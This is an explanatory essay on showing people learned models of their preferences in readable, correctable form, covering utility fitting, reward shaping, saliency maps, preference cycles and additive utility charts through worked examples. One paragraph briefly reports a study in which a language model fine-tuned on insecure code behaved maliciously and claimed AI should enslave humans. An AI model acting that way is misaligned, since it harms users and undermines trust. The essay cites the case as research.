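# Showing people a learned model of their preferences in a form they can read and correct

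## What is a learned model of a person's preferences, and when is it legible?

A learned preference model is a statistical model that predicts what a person would prefer. Software fits it to records of the person's behaviour, such as the options they chose, the ratings they gave, and the videos they watched or skipped. Streaming services and social networks use such models to decide what to show next, and AI companies train chatbots with models that pool the judgements of many people. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations think through hard choices, build smaller models with their clients.

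A learned model of a person's preferences is usually a set of numbers that the person never sees and could not read. Researchers in several fields have tried to turn those numbers into something the person can read and correct, such as a chart, a list of rules or a paragraph of text. Judging these attempts requires some knowledge of how software turns a person's choices into numbers.

### From choices to numbers

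"Preference" has several everyday senses. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to mean a subjective comparison of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". A preference in this sense differs from a choice. A tenant may prefer the top-floor flat but sign for the ground-floor one because their partner hates stairs. Software has only the signed lease from which to infer the tenant's preference.

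It does so with a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. In the simplest kind the number is a sum. A feature is a property of the option that the model uses, such as rent or travel time, and the feature's weight is the amount that one unit of it adds to utility or takes away. Suppose that someone has been choosing between flats to rent, and that software has fitted this function to their choices:

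u = −0.01 × monthly rent in euros − 0.10 × commute in minutes + 1 if there is a balcony

Flat A costs €800 a month, is 40 minutes from work and has no balcony. Flat B costs €1,000, is 15 minutes away and has a balcony.

| | Rent | Commute | Balcony | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | −8 | −4 | 0 | −12 |
| Flat B | −10 | −1.5 | +1 | −10.5 |

So the model ranks B above A. The minus signs on the scores don't matter, because adding 100 to every score wouldn't change any comparison. The ratios between the weights give the model's trade-offs. An extra minute of commuting lowers utility as much as an extra €10 of monthly rent, and a balcony makes up for €100 of monthly rent or ten minutes of commuting.

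People do not always take the option with the higher score, so the model also needs a rule for how often they will. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of choosing one option over another a logistic function of their difference in utility:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(B) − u(A)))

Here the difference is 1.5, which gives B an 82% chance. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%.

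Fitting uses this formula to find the weights from the person's recorded choices. The software starts with a guess at the weights and computes a penalty for each choice, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the current weights gave to the option the person chose. The penalty is 0.20 if the person chose B and 1.70 if they chose A. The software then adjusts the weights until the total penalty is as small as possible. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cautions that this procedure returns an answer whether or not the Bradley–Terry assumption holds for that person. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will still get a set of scores, though no scores could fit those preferences.

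Machine learning uses a close relative of the same assumption, called Boltzmann rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the field's most common model of choice. It multiplies utility by a number, β, that represents how reliably the person picks what they like. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

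Choosing between flats is a single decision, but a robot or software agent acts step by step. The counterpart of a utility function is then a reward function, which scores states or actions along the way. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would make sense of a person's recorded behaviour. It assumes that the person was acting, more or less competently, to collect as much total reward as they could.

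### What choices leave open

Inferring preferences from choices is difficult because many models fit the same choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would guess that small classes and the liberal arts influenced the choice. But Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and a standard Bradley–Terry model that includes alphabetical order as a feature treats it as an equally plausible cause.

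Different weights can predict the same choice between the two flats. If the rent weight stays at −0.01, the commute weight shrinks to −0.04 and the balcony weight rises to +2.5, flat A scores −9.6 and flat B −8.1. The difference is still 1.5, and B still has an 82% chance of being chosen, so this choice can't distinguish someone who mainly wants a short commute from someone who mainly wants a balcony. A third flat, at €1,000 and 15 minutes with no balcony, would distinguish them better, because its chance against flat A is 62% under the original weights and 27% under the altered ones. More choices would help, provided that balconies and short commutes did not keep appearing together. That is easy enough to arrange with three features, but not with the 4,096 numbers from a neural network that Wojtowicz and colleagues use to describe each option.

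Behaviour alone also cannot establish that a person was trying to get what they wanted. Suppose we reverse every sign in the flat formula, so that the tenant loves high rents and long journeys, but also assume that they reliably pick the flat they like less. The prediction is still 82% for B. This story is implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out stories like it. They also point out that missing a goal one could have reached does not prove a wish to miss it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would add the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which seems reasonable but does not come from the data.

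### Why show the model to the person

The most obvious reason to show someone a model of their preferences is to find errors in it. The person is another source of evidence, and often a quick one. A tenant who reads "a balcony is worth €250 a month to you" can reply at once that they have never cared about balconies, whereas software might need to observe dozens more choices to find that out.

Legibility also gives people standing to challenge what a model infers about them. Its inferences can affect what they see or what a machine does in their name, and Wojtowicz and colleagues object that opaque models leave people unable to inspect, contest or correct those inferences. This objection holds even when the model predicts well. A tenant may accept that they have always taken the cheapest flat and still dispute that they don't mind damp.

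As well as correcting a system's mistakes, people may want to steer it toward things their past behavior doesn't suggest. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a study of film and travel recommenders that work from written profiles, describes both kinds of edit. A user can delete a dislike that the software inferred wrongly, or add a new interest in horror films. Adding an interest doesn't always correct an error, since the old profile may have been accurate until the user changed their mind.

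Errors in the model matter more when a machine acts on it instead of only offering suggestions. If an agent can pay deposits, its owner should not have to learn from its actions that the balcony weight was wrong. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a case where researchers fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and the model then behaved maliciously far outside programming, even claiming that AI should enslave humans. The case is at best an analogy, because the researchers were training on examples of code, not modelling one person's tastes. But it illustrates how far a system can generalise from its data in a direction that any human reader would have rejected.

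### Legible, faithful, intelligible

The person sees a readable summary of the model, called a preference profile. The profile is legible if the person can judge from it whether the model's inferences about them are right. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for the editable interest profiles that Meta shows on Instagram and Facebook.

Legibility depends on two other properties, fidelity and intelligibility, and improving one can reduce the other. Fidelity is how closely the readable version matches either the full model or the person's own choices. Writers on the subject use the word in both senses, so the intended one should be specified each time. Intelligibility is how well a person can understand the readable version and use it to predict what the model would choose. A printout of 4,096 weights has perfect fidelity to the model but is hardly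 intelligible. The sentence "you like nice flats near work" is easy to understand but leaves out most of what the model contains.

The question "is this profile accurate?" is therefore ambiguous. It may be about whether the readable version matches the full model. For example, a profile for the tenant might mention rent and commute but leave out the balcony to save space. The full model scores flat B at −10.5, above the −11 it gives a flat that costs €950, is 15 minutes away and has no balcony. Anyone who relied on the profile would expect the other flat to rank higher, because B scores −11.5 without the point for its balcony. The profile misleads readers about what the model will do, even though it contains no false statement.

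Comparing the full model with the person's choices is a separate test that doesn't involve a profile. Researchers usually set aside some of the choices, fit the model to the rest, and measure held-out accuracy, the share of the reserved choices that the model predicts correctly. A model can score well on this test even if nobody understands it.

The readable version can also be compared with the person's view of themselves. The measure here is endorsement, the person's judgement that the profile describes them well. A tenant who rejects a profile may have found a fault in the summary or in the model behind it. They may also have chosen flats in a way that did not reflect what they wanted, or be mistaken about how they choose.

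In practice, a profile that a person rates highly does not always predict their choices well. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, had three language models describe the musical taste of 64 listeners from their streaming histories. Each listener rated 12 descriptions of themselves, mixed with five of other people, on a seven-point scale. The researchers then gave the same descriptions to a recommender, which had to pick out ten tracks that the listener had played from among a thousand that they had not. Listeners could clearly tell their own profiles from other people's. But the profiles they rated higher led to only slightly better recommendations, and for one of the three language models, to no improvement. This link may look weak partly because of noise, since the listeners were all volunteers from the staff of Deezer,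 the streaming company that ran the study, and the researchers did not try to optimise the recommender. But one listener's comment suggests that noise is not the only reason. They were sad that their profile left out carioca funk, which they love but seldom stream because they do not know how to find good tracks. Including it would have pleased this listener but made the profile worse at predicting what they stream.

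Users rejected roughly one in nine of the interests that Meta's system displayed to them. Guo and colleagues report that in 41% of those rejections, the user had viewed such content but had no personal interest in it. In those cases, the system had recorded the user's behaviour correctly but drawn the wrong inference from it. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore test their method both on held-out choices and by asking participants which of two profiles they prefer.

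### Is a utility function the right form?

Everything so far assumes that it makes sense to fit a utility function to a person, which some researchers deny. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the fullest case against it. A preference in the mathematical sense only ranks two options. Philosophers would call this a thin concept, because it records that someone prefers B to A but not why. The reasons also matter for prediction. A tenant who wanted a short commute because of a newborn child will weigh commutes differently in ten years, but the number −0.10 doesn't reflect that. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise criticizes preference relations for carrying no information about justification or social meaning. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods for tuning language models because they treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

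Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in adding the missing values as features, so that helpfulness or beauty gets a weight alongside rent, but they still think this falls short. Judging whether an act was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act advanced it, which is much more than looking up a property. The weighted sum also still measures every value on a single scale.

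That single scale is, to my reader's likely surprise, where the mathematics itself gives out.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a secure life without political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. An extra €10 a month on one side would decide between equally good options, but it would not decide this choice. A utility function cannot represent such a preference, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences and conclude that utility functions are at best approximate.

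They still see a use for such functions in narrow decisions without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. In these cases, they write, people are generally willing to trade their values off against one another, so a single score can represent what they want. Renting a flat is mostly this kind of decision, but it can stop being one if one of the flats is near an ailing parent.

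*A theory of requisite decision models* (Phillips, 1984), an older work in decision analysis, requires only that a model be sufficient to solve a particular problem. The analyst builds the model with the people who own the problem, and treats their unease about its results as a reason to develop it further. When no new intuitions arise, the model is good enough and the work stops. On this view, the tenant's formula only has to be good enough to choose a flat with, not a complete account of what they value. The tenant also has to be able to read it, because otherwise it could not prompt the unease that leads to revisions.

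This reply seems right for flats, but the objection still matters for how designers build a profile. A screen that displays "10 minutes of commute = €100 of rent" lets the tenant change the 100 to 150. But the tenant can't say that they refuse the trade altogether, or accept it only until the child starts school, unless the designers have provided a way to do so. Free text allows almost any answer, but *Full-Stack Alignment* criticises it for not specifying what a value is or how values are structured, which leaves unclear what the tenant's sentence should change in the profile.

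## Why is printing the model's weights not enough?

The simplest preference profile is a printed list of the model's features and weights. Even when there are only three familiar features, as in the tenant's case, the list can mislead readers about what the model will choose and how much the tenant's choices have established about their preferences.

### Units and ranges

Suppose that the flats on offer cost between €800 and €1,200 a month and are between 10 and 50 minutes from work.

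| Feature | Weight | Range on offer | Largest effect on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | −0.01 per euro | €400 | 4 |
| Commute | −0.10 per minute | 40 minutes | 4 |
| Balcony | +1 | no or yes | 1 |

Moving from the cheapest flat to the most expensive lowers utility by 4 points, and so does moving from the shortest commute to the longest. The balcony has the smallest effect. Someone who saw only the weights would think that the balcony mattered most and that the commute counted for ten times as much as the rent.

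The weights look different only because a euro is a small amount of rent and a minute is a fair amount of commuting. If the software measured rent in hundreds of euros and commutes in hours, the same model would have weights of −1 and −6. A tenant who doesn't notice this may change a weight that was already right. If they change the rent weight to −0.10 to match the commute weight, an extra minute of travel becomes worth €1 instead of €10. Flat A then scores −84 and flat B −100.5, so flat A, with its 40-minute commute, now ranks first.

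Multiplying each weight by the range of its feature, as charts of additive utilities do, solves the problem of units but makes the result depend on the list of flats. If the tenant looks only at flats between €950 and €1,050, rent can change utility by just 1 point, the same as a balcony. "Rent matters more to you than a balcony" was true of the first list but isn't true of this one, though the tenant's preferences haven't changed. A trade-off such as "€10 of rent per minute" holds for both lists, but it doesn't show which feature is likely to decide between the flats on a given list.

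### Different numbers, same preferences

A utility function also has no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same constant (a positive affine transformation) doesn't change any ranking or trade-off.

The overall size of the weights has some meaning in the Bradley–Terry model. Doubling them all raises the predicted chance that the tenant chooses flat B over flat A from 82% to 95%. But we cannot tell from the data whether the tenant cares twice as much or chooses twice as reliably, because only the product of the weights and the reliability parameter β affects the predictions. When one tenant's printed weights are all twice another's, the safest reading is that the first tenant chooses more consistently.

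A tenant's mistakes are useful because the error rate shows how close two options are. A tenant who never erred would reveal that they prefer B to A, but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for choices between sequences of steps, showing that noisy comparisons determine more about a reward function than perfect ones. The result assumes unlimited data and noise of exactly the Boltzmann form, so it describes the best case.

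Reward functions leave much more freedom than utility functions. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the best behaviour stays the same under a change now called potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step, a is the action, and s′ is the state after the step. The potential Φ assigns each state a number, which can be almost anything. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

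For example, suppose a household robot carries cups from the hall to the kitchen across a two-by-two grid. The hall and the kitchen are at opposite corners, and of the other two squares, one has a rug and one has tiles. The robot cannot move diagonally, and its task ends when it reaches the kitchen. Its owner wants the cups delivered and would prefer that the robot stay off the rug. The cluttered reward function below is the simple one after shaping, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 10 for the rug, −10 for the tiles and 0 for the hall and kitchen.

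| Step | Simple reward | Cluttered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to rug | −2 | 7 |
| Hall to tiles | 0 | −9 |
| Rug to kitchen | 10 | 0 |
| Tiles to kitchen | 10 | 20 |
| Rug to hall | 0 | −10 |
| Tiles to hall | 0 | 10 |

With the simple function, the route over the rug earns −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 and the route over the tiles earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. With the cluttered function, the rug route earns 7 + 0.9 × 0 = 7 and the tile route earns −9 + 0.9 × 20 = 9. So the robot takes the tiles either way. But an owner who read the cluttered column would see a reward for stepping on the rug and a penalty for stepping on the tiles, and reasonably conclude that the robot had learned their wishes backwards.

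The totals agree because the potentials cancel. Stepping onto the rug adds its discounted potential, and the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. Only the starting square's potential can remain in the total, and the robot's choices don't affect where it starts. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any transformation other than shaping and positive rescaling may change the best behaviour.

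Watching the owner carry cups wouldn't settle which column is right. Skalse and colleagues proved that even unlimited observation of a Boltzmann-rational person can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Comparisons of whole trips from the hall can't separate these two columns either. Noisy comparisons of fragments could, since the owner could say whether one step onto the rug is better or worse than nothing. But it's unclear whether people can answer such a question, because they may well give a step credit for where it leads, which would introduce shaping into their answers.

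### Searching for a readable equivalent

If many reward functions produce the same behaviour, software can search them for one that a person can read. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) frames this search as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find the function that scores best on a proxy for how easy a function is to understand, among all those equivalent to the learned one.

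They counted two reward functions as equivalent if the functions differ only by potential shaping. More functions can be treated as equivalent if the robot will only ever work in one environment. For example, if a step can end in either of two squares by chance, the designer may move reward from one outcome to the other as long as the average stays the same. Shaping is the more cautious choice because functions that differ only by shaping agree on the best behaviour in every environment.

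One of Jenner and Gleave's cost functions is the average absolute value of the reward over all steps. It favours sparse reward functions, with values near zero almost everywhere, so a reader has few steps to look at. Counting the non-zero rewards would be more direct, but gradient descent can't work with a count, and noise makes nearly every value in a learned reward function non-zero. Their other cost is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth trends. They also tried a logarithmic version of each. They don't expect any single cost to capture readability, and suggest computing the best reward function under each one and letting the user choose.

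The search adjusts only the potential, which in a grid is one number per square. In larger problems, a small neural network computes the numbers. Gradient descent changes them until the cost stops falling. The learned reward function can be of any kind because the software only needs to evaluate it.

In the cup-carrying robot example, the sparsity cost is rightly lower for the simple reward function, whose rewards add up to 22 ignoring signs, than for the cluttered one, whose six rewards add up to 56. But shaping the simple function with potentials of 9 for the hall and 10 each for the rug and the tiles lowers the total further, to 5.8. The rewards are then −2 for stepping onto the rug, −1.9 for each step back to the hall, and 0 for everything else, including reaching the kitchen. From this version the owner can see what the robot should avoid, but not that its goal is to reach the kitchen.

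Preprocessing worked better in Jenner and Gleave's own tests. They took a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square and disguised the reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random. Each time, preprocessing recovered a reward close to the original. It also worked on a grid whose original reward favoured a particular diagonal path, which is harder because that reward isn't sparse.

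Reward functions learned from data came out much worse. Jenner and Gleave trained some on simulated demonstrations and others on simulated preference comparisons in the same grids. After preprocessing, those learned from comparisons still looked very noisy, though the goal was sometimes easier to make out, and those learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. Results were better in mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. Preprocessing made the plots of reward over time clearly simpler, but some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects real errors in the learned function, because shaping can't remove those, and it would therefore be useful to someone auditing the model. However, they judged the plots themselves and did not test whether other people understood them better.

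Shaping preserves the best behaviour, but a learning algorithm may find that behaviour more easily with one version of the reward than with another, so the agent may not act as the readable version suggests. Shaping also changes individual rewards. In the robot's grid, the reward for stepping on the rug is −2 in one version and 7 in the other. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that presents preprocessing as a way to evaluate reward models, suggests that characteristics of the shaped reward may also apply to the original, but that does not hold for individual rewards.

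Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) later proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that each set of reward functions related by shaping has exactly one member with the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards, and gave a formula that finds it without a search. The designer still chooses how to weight the steps. Having a unique representative is very useful for checking whether two learned functions are equivalent, but it isn't guaranteed to be the easiest to read, since a small sum of squares can come from many small rewards instead of a few large ones.

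### Features that always appear together

Equivalent reward functions all lead to the same behaviour, so choosing among them is a matter of presentation. The choice is more serious when several models fit everything a person has done but predict different things about what that person would do next.

Suppose that the flats with balconies in the tenant's history were exactly the flats on the top floor. The tenant's choices then determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 1, the weights for balcony and top floor could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4. All three pairs predict the tenant's past choices equally well, but they give a first-floor flat with a balcony bonuses of 1, 0 and 5.

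The printout will show only one of these splits, and the fitting method decides which. A common method penalizes the squares of the weights, which would give each feature a weight of 0.5. The tenant would read that they care moderately about both, even though the software has no evidence for that split over the others. Held-out accuracy won't expose the problem if the held-out choices come from the same set of flats. To tell the splits apart, the software needs a choice involving a flat that has only one of the features, or it can ask the tenant, who probably knows. For large models, named dimensions may let people resolve such ties in the same way.

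This can happen with neural networks even on very simple tasks. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid game, where an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block. The network's input was a pair of images, one from before each step and one from after. Because covering the goal also hides it, the network could have learned either of two rules that fitted the data equally well. It could detect whether the agent had covered the goal, or it could output 0 if a goal was visible after the step and 1 otherwise.

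The researchers found this second rule with a saliency map, which shades each pixel by how much the predicted reward would change if the pixel changed slightly. For a weighted sum, that quantity is the weight, so a saliency map is the closest thing a neural network has to a printed table of weights. The map showed that the network mostly ignored the image from before the step, which the correct rule requires. When the researchers tested the network on made-up images, it predicted a reward close to 1 for an image with no goal and about 0 for an image with two goals, one of them under the agent.

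They also studied networks trained on Atari games, blurring patches of the screen instead of varying single pixels. In Seaquest, the most important region was the score display. The network could predict the reward by detecting a change in the score, without learning anything about the submarines in the game.

The maps couldn't show whether any of this mattered for behaviour. In a new grid with two goals, the learned function's outputs were badly wrong, but agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues concluded that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important, although multiplying every reward by a large constant doesn't change the best behaviour and swapping the rewards of the two best states can change it a great deal. Jenner and Gleave built on this conclusion when they proposed simplifying reward functions before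 plotting them.

Later work on language models gives another reason for caution. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two reward models of the kind developers use to train chatbots. Each model computes its final score as a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, each of which is a sum of contributions from the model's internal parts, so simple arithmetic gives each part's share of the score. Nadaf compared these shares with the results of an experiment that swapped a part's activity between a preferred answer and a rejected one and measured how much the score changed.

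The two methods ranked the parts differently. Their rank correlation, which would be close to 1 if they agreed, averaged −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, over about 695 pairs of answers per model. The second result is weaker evidence because that model mixes 19 separate objectives and Nadaf used the average of their weights. The methods probably disagree because other parts of the network compensate when one changes. So even an exact breakdown of a score can be a poor guide to what would change it.

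### Preferences or mistakes?

More varied flats would separate balconies from top floors, but the choices could still come from a tenant who loves high rents and reliably picks the flat they like less. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into actions, including any biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward function.

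Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are simple too. The tenant may want nothing and follow a fixed programme, value every act they perform for its own sake and choose perfectly, or hate every act they perform and always choose the worst. A short computer program can construct any of these accounts from a record of the tenant's behaviour, so none is much more complicated than the behaviour. A sensible account is longer because it has to include facts such as how much an expensive first viewing raises the rent the tenant will accept.

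Only part of this argument is proven. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reasonable programming language, the absurd accounts are among the simplest, and that reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an account of about the same complexity. They conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated, and support this with evidence of how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree over what counts as rational. The conjecture seems likely to be true, but the reversal result doesn't depend on it.

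A table of weights therefore depends on an assumption that it usually leaves out. In the flat example, this is the Bradley–Terry assumption. If the tenant was exhausted and signed for whatever they saw last, the same choices would call for different weights. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they can't come from observation alone. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, which is a good reason to show the tenant the model. The tenant's verdict still isn't final, because people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

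### Choices that no set of scores can fit

In all of the problems so far, too many models fit the person's answers, but sometimes no model fits them. Suppose someone compares three job offers and prefers A to B by 4 points, B to C by 4, and C to A by 1. No set of scores can reproduce these answers, because the first two would put A ahead of C by 8.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, that splits such answers into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. When the person has compared every pair equally often, each option's score is the sum of its margins, counting losses as negative, divided by the number of options. Job A gets (4 − 1)/3 = 1, B gets (−4 + 4)/3 = 0 and C gets (−4 + 1)/3 = −1. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the person's answers leaves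 the cyclic part.

| Comparison | Person's answer | Explained by scores | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B over C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

A chart of the scores alone would put A two points above C, though the person said they prefer C. It would also be identical to the chart of someone who gave consistent margins of 1, 1 and 2. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model has the same effect. If the margins are logarithms of the odds, which is one reading Jiang and colleagues allow, this person picks C over A 73% of the time, but a model fitted to equal numbers of choices from each pair would predict 33%.

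A large cycle is a warning that the ranking may be unreliable, and the chart doesn't show it. Jiang and colleagues call the cycle's size a certificate of reliability for the ranking. Here the squares of the answers add up to 33. The scores account for 6 and the cycle for 27, so the chart leaves out about four-fifths of what the person said. The same mathematics underlies the formula of Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, but the differences between scores are worth keeping in a ranking, whereas the corresponding differences between potentials only clutter a reward function.

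A cycle in someone's preferences isn't always a mistake. Suppose a person ranks three jobs A, B, C on pay, B, C, A on interest and C, A, B on location, and prefers whichever of two jobs ranks higher on more of these criteria. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria. Forcing these preferences into a single ranking would lose a real part of how the person decides. They might prefer to be told about the conflict and settle it themselves.

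The software can only find a loop if it asks enough questions. Had the person never compared A with C, the method would have returned scores of 4, 0 and −4, which would have fit the answers perfectly. If the person has compared every pair, checking every group of three is enough. When some comparisons are missing, a longer loop can remain even if every fully compared group of three is consistent, and Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options. They also separate small loops from large ones, which need different warnings. If nearly all the inconsistency lies in small loops among closely ranked options, the person can trust the ranking's broad order but not its fine detail. A food lover may have no stable order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, and still reliably prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first.

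## How can a utility function be drawn as scores and curves?

A chart can show a person's preferences one feature at a time if their utility is a sum of separate contributions. Decision analysts call such a function additive and write it as

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the features of the option x, and each uᵢ turns one feature into points. In the tenant's formula, the simplest case, each uᵢ is a weight times a quantity. The general form also allows curves, which can be drawn on a chart and can express preferences that no single weight can. For example, a tenant might not care about the length of a commute below 20 minutes, mind every minute between 20 and 40, and barely notice any beyond that.

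### When do the contributions add up?

Keeney and Raiffa set out the conditions for an additive function in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The main one is preferential independence, which means that the rate at which a person trades some features against one another does not depend on the levels of the rest. For example, a tenant who would pay €10 a month to save a minute of travel must be willing to pay that whether or not the flat has a balcony. With three or more features, if this holds for every group of them, an additive function can represent the preferences, given some technical assumptions. With only two features, the condition rules out very little, so an additive function requires a further condition.

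*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) calls independence a rather strong assumption and says that analysts often use the additive form because it is intuitive and easy to compute. Independence fails when one feature changes how useful another is. For example, a parking space is worth less to a tenant who can walk to work.

Gambles require a stricter condition. Suppose two letting agencies each assign flats by tossing a coin. The first gives the tenant either a cheap flat near work or an expensive one far away, and the second gives either a cheap flat far away or an expensive one nearby. Both offer an even chance of a low rent and an even chance of a short commute, so if the tenant's utility for gambles is additive, the two have the same expected score and the tenant must be indifferent. But a cautious tenant would choose the second agency, because it never assigns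 the expensive, distant flat. So a chart that describes someone's choices between flats they have viewed may not accurately show which risks they would want a software agent to take for them.

### The tenant's chart

The tenant's chart has three panels. In the rent panel, a straight line falls from 4 points at €800 to 0 at €1,200. In the commute panel, the line falls from 4 points at 10 minutes to 0 at 50. The balcony has only two levels, so a single bar 1 point high is enough. The panels share a vertical scale, so the reader can compare the heights of the lines and the bar.

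Points mean little to most people, but the rent line shows that one point is worth €100 a month. The software can therefore relabel the whole chart in euros without changing the trade-offs, which are still €10 for a minute of commuting and €100 for the balcony.

| | Rent | Commute | Balcony | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A (€800, 40 minutes, no balcony) | €400 | €100 | €0 | €500 |
| Flat B (€1,000, 15 minutes, balcony) | €200 | €350 | €100 | €650 |

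Flat B is €150 ahead, which means the model predicts that the tenant would be equally likely to choose either flat if B's rent rose by €150. The tenant can check this prediction against their own feelings.

The conversion is this simple only while the rent line is straight. Suppose the tenant's budget gets tight at €1,000, so each extra euro of rent lowers the score by 0.005 points below that level and by 0.015 points above it. If a minute of commuting still lowers the score by 0.10 points, it is worth €20 for flats under €1,000 and less than €7 for flats over it. A label reading "1 minute = €10" would be wrong in both ranges, and the chart would have to show the rent at which its prices apply.

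### Inferring curves from a ranking

The tenant's lines are straight because the formula allows only straight lines. In *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (1982), Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos introduced UTA (*utilités additives*), a method that also infers the shapes. The person ranks a handful of options they know well, and the software searches for curves that would put those options in the same order.

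The designer first marks a few breakpoints on each axis, say at rents of €800, €1,000 and €1,200, and joins them with straight pieces. The only unknowns are then the heights of the curves at the breakpoints, and every requirement is a linear equation or inequality in those heights:

- a curve never falls as its feature gets better;
- the worst level of each feature scores 0, and the scores of the best levels add up to 1;
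- each option scores higher than the next one down in the person's ranking by at least a small margin, and tied options score the same.

Linear programming, a standard way to optimise under such constraints, finds suitable heights. Some rankings don't fit any additive function, so the program includes error terms for how far the curves overrate or underrate each option, and minimises their sum. If the sum is zero, the curves reproduce the ranking exactly. Otherwise the analyst can add breakpoints, ask the person to reconsider, or accept an approximate fit.

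A bend at €1,000 may reflect where the designer put a breakpoint rather than anything in the tenant's budget. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) removes the corners by replacing the straight pieces with smooth polynomial curves, but the designer still decides how flexible the curves are.

A more serious problem is that very different curves can fit the same ranking. *UTA Methods & Applications* (Siskos, 2018) gives the example of a traveller who ranks five ways to cross a city.

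| | Price | Minutes | Chance of a seat | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban train | 3 | 10 | little | 1 |
| Metro, first option | 4 | 20 | great | 2 |
| Metro, second option | 2 | 20 | none | 2 |
| Bus | 6 | 40 | none | 3 |
| Taxi | 30 | 30 | great | 4 |

The program can reproduce this ranking without error using many different sets of curves. In one set, price has 94% of the total weight. In another, price has 5% and journey time 95%, nearly all of it for cutting the trip from 20 minutes to 10. In a third, comfort has 43%. Siskos averages the three and gets 51% for price, 34% for time and 15% for comfort. The average also reproduces the ranking, but a traveller who saw only those three percentages would take them for a finding about their tastes, even though the ranking fits someone who gives the fare little weight equally well.

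### Keeping every function that fits

Greco and colleagues use a form of robust ordinal regression that keeps every additive function compatible with the person's answers and reports what holds for all of them. It also drops the breakpoints, so any curve is allowed as long as it never falls when the feature improves.

For each pair of options, the software solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest difference in score that any compatible function gives. If the smallest difference is zero or more, every compatible function scores the first option at least as high as the second, and Greco and colleagues call the preference necessary. If only the largest is zero or more, they call it possible.

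Suppose the tenant has answered only one question, choosing a flat at €1,000 with a 15-minute commute over one at €800 with a 40-minute commute. Neither flat has a balcony. The software also assumes that a lower rent, a shorter commute or a balcony never makes a flat worse for the tenant.

| Would the tenant prefer… | …to this flat? | Compatible functions that agree |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000, 15 minutes, balcony | €800, 40 minutes, no balcony | all |
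| €1,000, 15 minutes, balcony | €800, 40 minutes, balcony | all |
| €1,200, 15 minutes, no balcony | €1,000, 40 minutes, no balcony | some |
| €1,000, 40 minutes, balcony | €800, 40 minutes, no balcony | some |

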